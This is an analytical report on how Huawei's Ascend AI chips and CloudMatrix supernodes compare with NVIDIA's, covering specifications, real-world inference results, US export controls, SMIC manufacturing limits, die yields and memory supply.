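# NVIDIA and Huawei Ascend: China's Push for Its Own AI Chips

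## How Ascend chips compare with NVIDIA's, one against one

Ascend is a line of AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones. It is China's main alternative to the chips of NVIDIA, the American company whose processors are the dominant choice for building and running AI models. US export rules keep NVIDIA's best products out of China, so it matters a good deal how far Huawei is behind. The size of the gap depends on what one compares: single chips, the machines Huawei assembles from hundreds or thousands of them, the number of chips it can produce, or the models Chinese laboratories build with them. Analysts disagree even about single chips, which seem the easiest to compare, including which of Huawei's own is the strongest.

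### What an AI chip consists of

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplication and addition on a very large scale. NVIDIA calls its accelerators GPUs, and Huawei calls its own NPUs. The processor does its calculations on a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The memory that holds the model sits next to the die. It is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies connected to the processor by thousands of short wires. A processor die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, according to a 2026 comparison of the two companies by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Designers who want more silicon put several dies side by side in one package, and "chip" usually means the whole package.

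Engineers rate AI chips by their arithmetic speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), and by their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand teraFLOPS. Training a model requires both high arithmetic speed and high bandwidth. Running a finished model, called inference, begins with prefill, which processes the prompt and depends mainly on arithmetic speed. The model then generates its answer in a stage called decode, which depends mainly on bandwidth because each new piece of text requires another pass through the model's data in memory.

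Arithmetic speed also depends on the number format. FP16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Halving the length makes numbers less precise, but typically lets a chip process twice as many per second. Speeds in FP4 and FP16 are therefore not directly comparable.

US controls restrict both the chips China can buy and the tools it needs to make its own. In 2019, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the first Trump administration cut off Huawei's access to US technology, and in 2020 it barred Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes NVIDIA's dies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), which argues for keeping the controls, says that in October 2022 Washington banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020. The United States and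 its allies also withhold the most advanced machines for printing circuits on wafers, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, remains at roughly the 7 nm generation (the label indicates how densely a factory can pack transistors). In December 2024 Washington extended the controls to HBM. In December 2025, however, the second Trump administration announced plans to loosen the chip controls by letting NVIDIA sell China its H200, the strongest AI chip Washington had approved for export there.

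### From the 910 to the 950

In 2019, Huawei was ahead of NVIDIA on rated speed. Its Ascend 910, made by TSMC, was rated at 256 TFLOPS in FP16, about twice the speed of the V100, then NVIDIA's leading chip. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official behind the Council's analysis, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the 910 was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world. Huawei then lost TSMC as its manufacturer. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, combines two 910B processors in one package, and its rated speed of 752 TFLOPS is twice the 910B's 376.

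The 2026 Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same compute dies. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is mainly for prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory for decode and training. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented both in a September 2025 speech. The 950DT was due in the last quarter of 2026, and ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported on 20 November that the first cluster built on it had started work the week before.

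The table compares these chips with four of NVIDIA's, with speeds in TFLOPS. The data come from Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), Huawei's roadmap as given in Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a specification list from Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI. "Yes" means the chip supports the format but the table gives no speed for it.

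| Chip | Year | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory and bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | 256 | no | no | 32 GB, 1.3 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | no | no | 64 GB, 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 2024–25 | 752 | no | no | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | yes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | yes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | no | 80 GB, 3.3 TB/s |
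| NVIDIA H200 | 2024 | about as H100 | about as H100 | no | faster than H100 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2024 | under 1/6 of H200 | under 1/6 of H200 | no | above 1.1 TB/s |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | yes | 13,500 | 288 GB, 8 TB/s |

The H20 is a weakened H200 that NVIDIA designed to comply with US export limits. Because its memory was still fast, the US government privately told chip companies in April 2025 that the controls also covered any chip with more than 1.1 TB/s of bandwidth.

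### Why the newer chip can rate lower

US regulators compare chips across number formats with a single measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP in both formats. If the formats give different results, regulators use the highest.

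- Ascend 910C: about 800 × 16 = 12,800
- Ascend 950DT: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000
- NVIDIA H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- NVIDIA B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

(The figure for the 910C is a round one. The table's 752 TFLOPS would give 12,032, and Huawei's rating of 300 PFLOPS for a machine with 384 of these chips works out at 781 TFLOPS each.)

By this measure, the Ascend 950 is at least a third below its predecessor. The Council on Foreign Relations emphasized this drop and suggested that Chinese factories might be struggling to produce strong AI chips at scale. Yet Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's "most powerful" chip.

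A 950 can run an FP8 model faster than a 910C despite having a lower TPP, because the 910C has no native FP8. A developer with an FP8 model can run its calculations on a 910C in FP16, at about 750 trillion a second, or convert the model to INT8, a format of eight-bit whole numbers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has converted its model to INT8, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). A 950 does FP8 calculations directly at 1,000 trillion a second, and FP4 calculations at 2,000 trillion. Its TPP is still lower because TPP gives a 16-bit calculation twice the weight of an 8-bit one. The 910C may still be slightly faster for work that needs FP16, but Cunningham estimates that it uses about three times as much energy as the 950DT for each token, the word fragment in which models read and write.

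To add up production of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C has no FP8 speed, so Epoch divides its FP16 speed by the H100's 989 TFLOPS instead. A 910C then counts as about 0.76 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.51, so Huawei's "most powerful" chip counts for two-thirds as much as its predecessor.

McGuire guessed in 2025 that the rating fell because Huawei might be going from two dies to one. According to Epoch's later account, the 950 still has two dies, but each is roughly 400 square millimetres instead of 665, probably because small dies are easier to make without defects. That is 40 percent less silicon for about a third less TPP, so each square millimetre delivers slightly more than before. The rating fell because the package contains less silicon, not because the design got worse, and the smaller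 dies suggest that Huawei has little confidence in SMIC's process.

### The 60 percent finding

Rated speed is only an upper limit. The best-known claim about how the 910C performs in practice is that it delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* spread the figure in English and credited it to DeepSeek researchers, without naming the model, the number format or any other test conditions. Qi, in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, words it more cautiously as "up to 60 percent" and traces it to an article by AGIHunt, an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat that was reporting someone else's test. The market research firm TrendForce points to the same account, which also warned that Chinese chips were unreliable over long training runs.

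The 60 percent figure is plausible. On paper the 910C has 76 percent of the H100's FP16 speed and nearly all of its memory bandwidth. A real result of 60 percent would mean that Huawei's chip falls further short of its rating than NVIDIA's does, as one would expect from younger software. Blablová and Rahman convert the finding to a speed by taking 60 percent of the H100's rated 989 TFLOPS, which gives 593 TFLOPS, or about 80 percent of the 910C's own rating. That is probably too high, because they note that the H100 reaches only 700 to 750 TFLOPS in tests. Sixty percent of that is 420 to 450 TFLOPS, less than 60 percent of the 910C's rating. Inference is a poor measure of arithmetic speed in any case, since decode is limited by memory access much of the time.

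The finding has also changed in the retelling. The Council on Foreign Relations writes in one place that the 910C performs "60 percent as well" as the H100, and in another that the H100 is "60 percent better". The second claim would put the 910C at 62.5 percent of the H100's performance, so the discrepancy is small. An appendix to the same analysis applies the figure to the H200 instead. This flatters Huawei, because the H200 has faster memory and 60 percent of its performance would be a better result.

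A newer rule of thumb dates from July 2026, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, equated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of NVIDIA's B series in a leaked talk with investors. Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio with an engineering model of the 950DT and the GB300, the form in which NVIDIA sells the B300 in 72-chip racks. NVIDIA's estimated advantage was about two to one in memory, five to one in raw arithmetic, three to one in inference, and eight or ten to one in training. The order makes sense because decode depends on memory, where Huawei is closest, while training depends on arithmetic and on constant traffic between chips.

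In December, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made the bolder claim that its M4 model runs at 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, equal to what rival models achieve on a GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But the models differ, and M4 moves part of its working data onto solid-state drives to get around the shortage of fast memory. The result may therefore owe a lot to M4 itself, and it is weak evidence of how the chips compare.

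### Seventeen times, or four years

In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American chips had about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's best, and expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. A few months earlier, McGuire had told ChinaTalk that it would be 26 in the third quarter of 2027. Both forecasts are sensitive to assumptions about chips that do not exist yet.

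Epoch AI gets similar multiples: 6.75 now, from 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 for NVIDIA against 2 for Huawei, and about 17.5 in 2027. It also says Huawei is three to four years behind and will remain so until at least 2030. Its main evidence is that the first Ascend chip to come near NVIDIA's B200, a product of late 2024, would be the Ascend 970 in late 2028. The multiple can grow while the lag stays the same because NVIDIA's chips now improve faster than they used to.

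After Epoch wrote, Huawei announced on 17 September 2026 that the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned (Cooter, 2026, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*). The Chinese report *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) gives the chip's specifications as 2 PFLOPS in FP8, 4 PFLOPS in FP4, up to 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth.

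Epoch's estimate of the lag still holds for the 960DT. Its 2 PFLOPS in FP8 is almost exactly the speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Huawei will be matching a chip more than four years older. The multiple would shrink, though. A ratio of 17.5 fits an NVIDIA chip with 35 PFLOPS in FP4 against the 950's 2, but against the 960DT's 4 it would be just under 9. The 960DT would also equal the B300's memory capacity and exceed its bandwidth, but NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, has a bandwidth of 22 TB/s.

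李 reports that the 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, will have an FP4 speed of 8 PFLOPS. That speed could matter more than the new date, since it is double what Xu had promised for the 960 and equal to the plan for the 970 a year later. If Huawei delivers it, the 960PR would come near the B200 in that one format a little under three years after NVIDIA released the B200, slightly sooner than Epoch's range. The report is weak evidence for revising a forecast. 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, covers the same speech and gives the dates but not this speed, and "ready" does not mean that customers have the chip. The 970 and 980 are still due in 2028 and 2029.

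### Where rated speed misleads

A customer who can buy two Huawei chips for the price of one NVIDIA chip may not care much how powerful each one is. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, half its advantage per chip. Both chips provide 0.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar, so the 950DT may be close to fair value for decode, although the buyer has to house, connect and maintain twice as many chips. Huawei has published no authoritative price, so the 950DT figure is a guess, but Blablová and Rahman found similar parity in an earlier generation, when the 910B, at around $16,000, offered as much arithmetic per dollar as the H100 at its original $44,000.

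Huawei's software, CANN, is far less mature than NVIDIA's CUDA, so Epoch AI expects the gap in real use to be wider than the specifications suggest. Software can affect performance so much that a sevenfold difference in rated speed is only a starting point for comparison. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked a new DeepSeek model on an accelerator from AMD, NVIDIA's American rival. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised its output more than a hundredfold on the same hardware by improving the code and switching from FP8 to FP4. On NVIDIA's GB300, Epoch notes, one serving program produced nearly five times as many tokens as another.

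### Stacked logic

Transistor density underlies the long-range forecasts. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and the TSMC process for Rubin at 224 million. Xu concedes that mainland China will lag in manufacturing processes for "a relatively long time". Huawei still plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the 950 and the 970. SMIC's next process adds only about 20 percent in density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

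After that, Huawei wants to stack logic dies using a technique called LogicFolding, which places one die on top of another and joins their copper pads directly. The transistors stay the same size, but each square millimetre holds two layers of them, and some signals travel a short vertical distance instead of along a long horizontal wire. Huawei is starting with smartphones, and reports 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed for its 2026 phone chip using LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031.

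Stacking dies is easier to learn on a phone chip than on an Ascend, because a phone chip is small and draws perhaps 10 watts rather than hundreds. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies working leaves only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. If dies are paired at random and stacked, about half of the phone pairs work but only about one in a hundred of the large pairs do, before counting any failures in the bonding.

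NVIDIA is expected to stack dies before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, planned for 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that this would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for Ascend chips at that time. The estimate assumes that both of Feynman's layers use the 1.6 nm process. Chipmakers often combine an older layer with a newer one, and if NVIDIA does so, its roughly fourfold lead in density would be smaller.

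## CloudMatrix 384: many weaker chips used as one machine

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to Xu, it began work on its interconnect in 2019 because it had no access to advanced manufacturing processes and looked for gains from combining chips instead. CloudMatrix 384, the first large machine from this work, has more total computing power and memory than the NVIDIA rack it competes with, but it uses more than five times as many chips and about four times as much electricity.

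### What a supernode is

In an ordinary AI cluster, the chips inside a server, usually eight, exchange data over fast links, while the servers exchange data over a much slower network, often at around 50 GB/s. Engineers therefore put the parts of a model that communicate constantly in the same server, which limits those parts to eight chips.

A supernode (SuperPoD in Huawei's English) extends the fast links to hundreds of chips in many servers, a group engineers call a scale-up domain. The chips share one system of memory addresses, so each can read or write another's memory almost as if it were its own. Over an ordinary network, the two sides first have to register the memory and exchange keys. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found this preparation about nine times faster on Huawei's network. Shared addressing is also part of Huawei's definition of a supernode, which 杨 reports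 as closely linked computing nodes that behave logically like one computer.

NVIDIA's counterpart is the NVL72, a single rack of 72 GPUs. Each GPU can send 900 GB/s to the others in the rack but, according to Epoch AI, only about 100 GB/s outside it.

### Inside CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 is the cloud version of a machine that Huawei launched in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Each of its 48 servers holds eight Ascend 910C chips, four general-purpose CPUs and seven switch chips, which makes 384 AI chips and 192 CPUs. The servers fill 12 racks. Four more racks hold a second layer of switches, in seven groups of 16, and each switch chip in a server connects to all 16 switches in one group. Every second-layer switch has 48 ports, one for each server.

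The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it. This makes the network non-blocking, so every chip can send at its full rate of about 400 GB/s at once without waiting for a shared link. UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for these links, also covers the CPUs, so an AI chip can fetch data directly from a CPU's memory. Traffic to other supernodes and to the rest of the data centre uses two separate, slower networks.

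The racks are too far apart for copper cables, so Huawei connects them with optical fibre. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers, or 18 for each AI chip. These modules turn electrical signals into light and back. NVIDIA announced a similar machine with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the transceivers and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

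Communication is slower between servers than within one. Zuo and colleagues say that going between servers reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Two later papers found larger differences. Hu and colleagues measured 170 GB/s and 0.7 microseconds within a server, against 150 GB/s and 2.1 microseconds between servers. (A 910C has two dies, each with about half of the chip's 400 GB/s.) *UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports delays of 0.9 microseconds within a server and 2.5 between servers. An extra microsecond or two hardly affects a long transfer, but it adds up when running a model requires many short messages.

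### Against NVIDIA's rack

The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares CloudMatrix 384 with the GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's leading rack when CloudMatrix appeared. The speeds are for BF16, a 16-bit number format.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic (BF16) | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
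| Memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

Each Ascend chip delivers 0.78 PFLOPS, less than a third of the NVIDIA GPU's 2.5, but CloudMatrix 384 has 5.3 times as many chips as the NVIDIA system.

Comparing the machines in BF16 favours Huawei. The 910C is fastest in INT8, at about 1.5 PFLOPS per chip, or about 580 PFLOPS for the whole machine. A rack of 72 B300s, the successor to the GPUs in the table, reaches 972 PFLOPS in FP4. A developer whose model works well in four-bit numbers could therefore do more arithmetic on one NVIDIA rack than on Huawei's sixteen.

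CloudMatrix uses 559 kW for 300 PFLOPS, or 1.87 watts per teraFLOPS. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack uses 0.81 watts, so Huawei needs 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic. Patel and colleagues, whose analysis Tom's Hardware was reporting, put the ratio at 2.6 in their subtitle and 2.5 in their text, probably because they assume a different power draw for the NVL72. If CloudMatrix draws 559 kW in every version, a ratio of 2.5 implies about 134 kW for the NVL72 and a ratio of 2.6 about 129 kW, compared with the 145 kW behind the 2.3 figure. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory, because Huawei uses 1.8 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth.

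### When the extra power matters

Tom's Hardware puts the 2025 electricity price in some Chinese regions at $56 per megawatt-hour. At that price, electricity for CloudMatrix costs about $274,000 a year, not counting cooling, compared with about $119,000 for NVIDIA racks with the same BF16 speed. The difference is roughly $400 a year for each Ascend chip, which is small compared with the $16,000 or so that buyers paid for the older and weaker 910B. Even if electricity cost several times as much, the extra power use would not decide whether the machine was worth buying.

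CloudMatrix's higher power use for the same amount of computing matters much more where a data centre cannot get a bigger grid connection. A site with 100 MW for computing could run about 179 CloudMatrix machines, for a total of 54,000 PFLOPS, or 690 NVL72 racks, for a total of 124,000 PFLOPS. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but not of power, because since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Using more power to make up for weaker chips is therefore sensible in China, though it would be a poor choice wherever electricity is the bottleneck.

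Cheap electricity doesn't ease China's chip shortage, though. Matching the BF16 speed of one NVL72, which has 72 GPUs, takes about 230 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei's approach therefore needs about three times as many chips, in a country that has trouble making them.

### Why mixture-of-experts models fit

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion for each token. In each of its expert layers, a router picks eight of 256 experts. Because the experts are on different chips, the system has to send each token's data to the right chips and collect the results in each of these layers. According to research cited by Liu and colleagues, this traffic takes up about 47 percent of running time on average.

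A fast network lets Huawei spread a model's experts across many chips. For decode, Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 160 chips, with one expert per layer on each of the 320 dies. No die has to run several experts in turn, which helps when each die is slow. They also compared communication times with those of DeepSeek's own software on NVIDIA H800 servers with an ordinary network. With 256 processors, sending out the tokens took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 194 on the H800s, while collecting the results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on the H800s.

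NVIDIA's users can recover part of that difference in software by computing on one batch of tokens while another is in transit. Zuo and colleagues cite a 35 percent gain from this technique on H100 clusters. On CloudMatrix the gain was only 6 to 9 percent, because data transfers caused less delay there.

With faster links, the time processors spend waiting for one another matters more. Liu and colleagues found that this synchronisation could take about 15 percent of the time for an exchange. Their redesigned software cut the exchange's delay by up to 52 percent, but cut the time to produce each token by at most 11 percent. Hu and colleagues rewrote the communication library and increased throughput 1.9 times on one production inference workload. Huawei's earlier software must have left much of the hardware idle if gains that large were still available in 2026.

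### Huawei's serving test

The best-known performance figures for CloudMatrix come from Zuo and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1 in INT8 on 256 of its chips. They report 6,688 tokens per second per chip in prefill, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. In decode, they report 1,943 tokens per second per chip when each user waits at most 50 milliseconds between tokens, and 538 when the limit is 15 milliseconds.

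The prefill figure is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts; the measured figure was 5,655. The decode result assumes that the model correctly predicts one extra token ahead 70 percent of the time.

The table compares these results with published results for NVIDIA chips. SGLang is an open-source program for running models. The H800 figures come from a performance profile that DeepSeek published.

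| System | Prefill, tokens/s | Prefill per TFLOPS | Decode, tokens/s | Decode per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, CloudMatrix | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that their system is more efficient than NVIDIA's by dividing throughput by each chip's rated eight-bit speed, about 1,500 TFLOPS for the 910C and 1,979 for the NVIDIA chips. That is a fair measure of how well the software uses the arithmetic units, but customers get the undivided throughput, which is 11 or 12 percent higher on the H100. Arithmetic speed is also an odd basis for comparing decode, which depends mainly on memory. Dividing by memory bandwidth instead puts the H100 about 7 percent ahead, although it had the advantage of a larger batch and took 56 milliseconds per token, which is over Huawei's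 limit.

Even so, 90 percent of an H100 is far better than the 60 percent reported earlier for the 910C. The fast network, the INT8 format and Huawei's careful tuning probably all contributed. But the NVIDIA results came from older chips in ordinary clusters, not from a supernode like the NVL72, so they are of little use in predicting how CloudMatrix would compare with one.

Nobody outside Huawei and its collaborators has confirmed the results. Zuo and colleagues work at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), by a Huawei team, reports a higher peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token, but the team's usual target in production is a stricter 35 milliseconds. The papers by Hu and by Liu have university researchers as lead authors and Huawei engineers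 as co-authors. Their findings are somewhat more credible because they are partly unflattering to Huawei.

### From 384 chips to 8,192

With the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, Huawei is trying to take the idea much further. The full version has 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, covers 1,000 square metres and delivers 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as NVIDIA's 2026 rack and 6.7 times the computing power. His comparison counts each NVIDIA package as two GPUs. If each package is counted as one chip, Huawei's system has 114 times as many chips, and each NVIDIA chip has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend.

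Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips, according to Epoch AI. Its design instead joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, while traffic between distant ones shares links that may be congested. *UB-Mesh* (2025), Huawei's paper on the design, explains that many jobs will not need the whole machine, and that the top layer lets an operator divide it among customers with full bandwidth inside each part. DeepSeek-R1 would fit into three racks if it ran on 160 chips, as in the serving test. A training run across all 8,192 chips would depend much more on the shared links.

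Epoch AI's main objection is that Huawei does not publish the machine's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half. This rate shows how much the shared links limit the chips. With 1 TB/s per chip, a non-blocking machine of this size would need about 4,100 TB/s. Huawei advertises 16,000 TB/s, but that figure is 8,192 chips multiplied by the 2 TB/s that each can send and receive in total, so it would be the same however little bandwidth the links between the halves had.

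Huawei's evidence for large supernodes is a simulation. As 杨 reports, Huawei said in September 2026 that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in clusters of ordinary servers. In its simulation of 100,000 chips, replacing eight-chip servers with supernodes of about 4,000 chips multiplied utilisation by 2.75. Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that training uses. That gain is hard to reconcile with the 40 percent figure, because eliminating communication that took 40 percent of the time would speed up training only 1.67 times. A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take at least 64 percent of the time, or some other improvement that Huawei did not describe. The simulation makes a benefit plausible, but it is poor evidence for the size of that benefit, and it did not cover a supernode of 8,192 chips.

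### What Huawei has installed

By September 2025, Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 910C supernodes. A year later it gave the total as more than 1,000, according to both 杨 and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That would be about 384,000 chips if every machine had all 384. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) mistakenly attributes the 1,000 machines to the newer Ascend 950. Huawei said only that the 950 supernode was in commercial use at scale.

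It did not say how large those 950 machines were. The one it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, which is a single pod of the full design, and 董 says the 8,192-chip version is planned for the fourth quarter. The first known cluster with the 950DT did not start work until November, so the supernodes already in use in September probably contained the 950PR.

The air-cooled version of the Ascend 960 supernode is due in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth. The machine uses near-packaged optics, which convert signals to light beside the chip instead of in a module at the edge of the board. The shorter electrical path saves energy. Huawei says 5,500 near-packaged optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kW. (TechNode reports 40,000 modules, but the higher number better matches the capacity of the new units.) Huawei also expects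 the machine to run twice as long between failures.

The 960 supernode has 4,096 chips, fewer than the 15,488 that Xu announced in 2025. Because each 960 is twice as fast as a 950, the supernode will still match the 8,000 PFLOPS of the full Atlas 950, with half as many chips to connect.

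## How many chips Huawei can make, and what they add up to

Every supernode takes hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips, and Huawei cannot make enough of them. In 2026 it will probably produce about 1.5 million, a quarter as many as NVIDIA. Because each chip is also weaker than NVIDIA's, they add up to less than 4 percent of the computing power NVIDIA produces. Huawei is mainly short of memory, though it may also be short of processor dies.

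### Printing 7 nm chips without the newest machines

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. TSMC prints its densest layers with extreme-ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses deep-ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. It prints lines finer than one exposure allows by splitting a layer's pattern into parts and printing them one after another, aligning each pass with the last to within a few nanometres. The extra passes take more machine time, so the factory produces fewer wafers, and each pass can add defects.

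SMIC reaches about half the density of the process TSMC uses for NVIDIA's Rubin, and it is still improving. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process. The teardown found higher density but a significant efficiency gap with foreign chips.

SMIC does not publish its capacity or yield (the share of dies that work) for these processes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It describes the yields as "poor" but gives no number.

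SMIC's financial results are a poor guide to Ascend production. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older kinds of chip. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) lists power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which are AI processors, among the AI-related products behind the unexpectedly strong results.

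### Why the 950 has smaller dies

If defects fall on a wafer at random, the yield, or share of dies without any defects, drops exponentially as dies get larger: Y = exp(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of the phone dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that defect density to Huawei's two AI chips, each of which needs two working dies. The number of dies per wafer is approximate and assumes a standard 300 mm wafer.

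| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 140 |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |

One wafer would yield 3.5 times as many 950s as 910Cs. Each 950 counts for only two-thirds as much computing power as a 910C, but the wafer would still deliver more than twice as much in total. The 950 is therefore a sensible product for SMIC's factories, even though its specifications look like a step backwards.

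The defect density is illustrative, and the 70 percent is an assumption, not a measurement from SMIC. Chipmakers can also rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. With fewer defects, the advantage of small dies shrinks but does not disappear.

### The dies that came from TSMC

Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because it had a stock of them from a better factory. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. The purchase broke US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way.

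That would have been enough for everything Huawei shipped in the next two years. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Together those chips contain between 2 and 2.5 million dies. SMIC supplied some of them, but Huawei's output in those years is poor evidence of what SMIC can produce.

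A teardown of the 910C supports this. It found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean manufacturers. It covered only some chips, though, and others may have had SMIC dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. They thought SMIC would have enough capacity by then to replace it, and that memory would limit Huawei's production instead.

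### Why memory became the tighter limit

A 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks of HBM, and at the end of 2024 China made almost none of its own. The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly overall. Other sources brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

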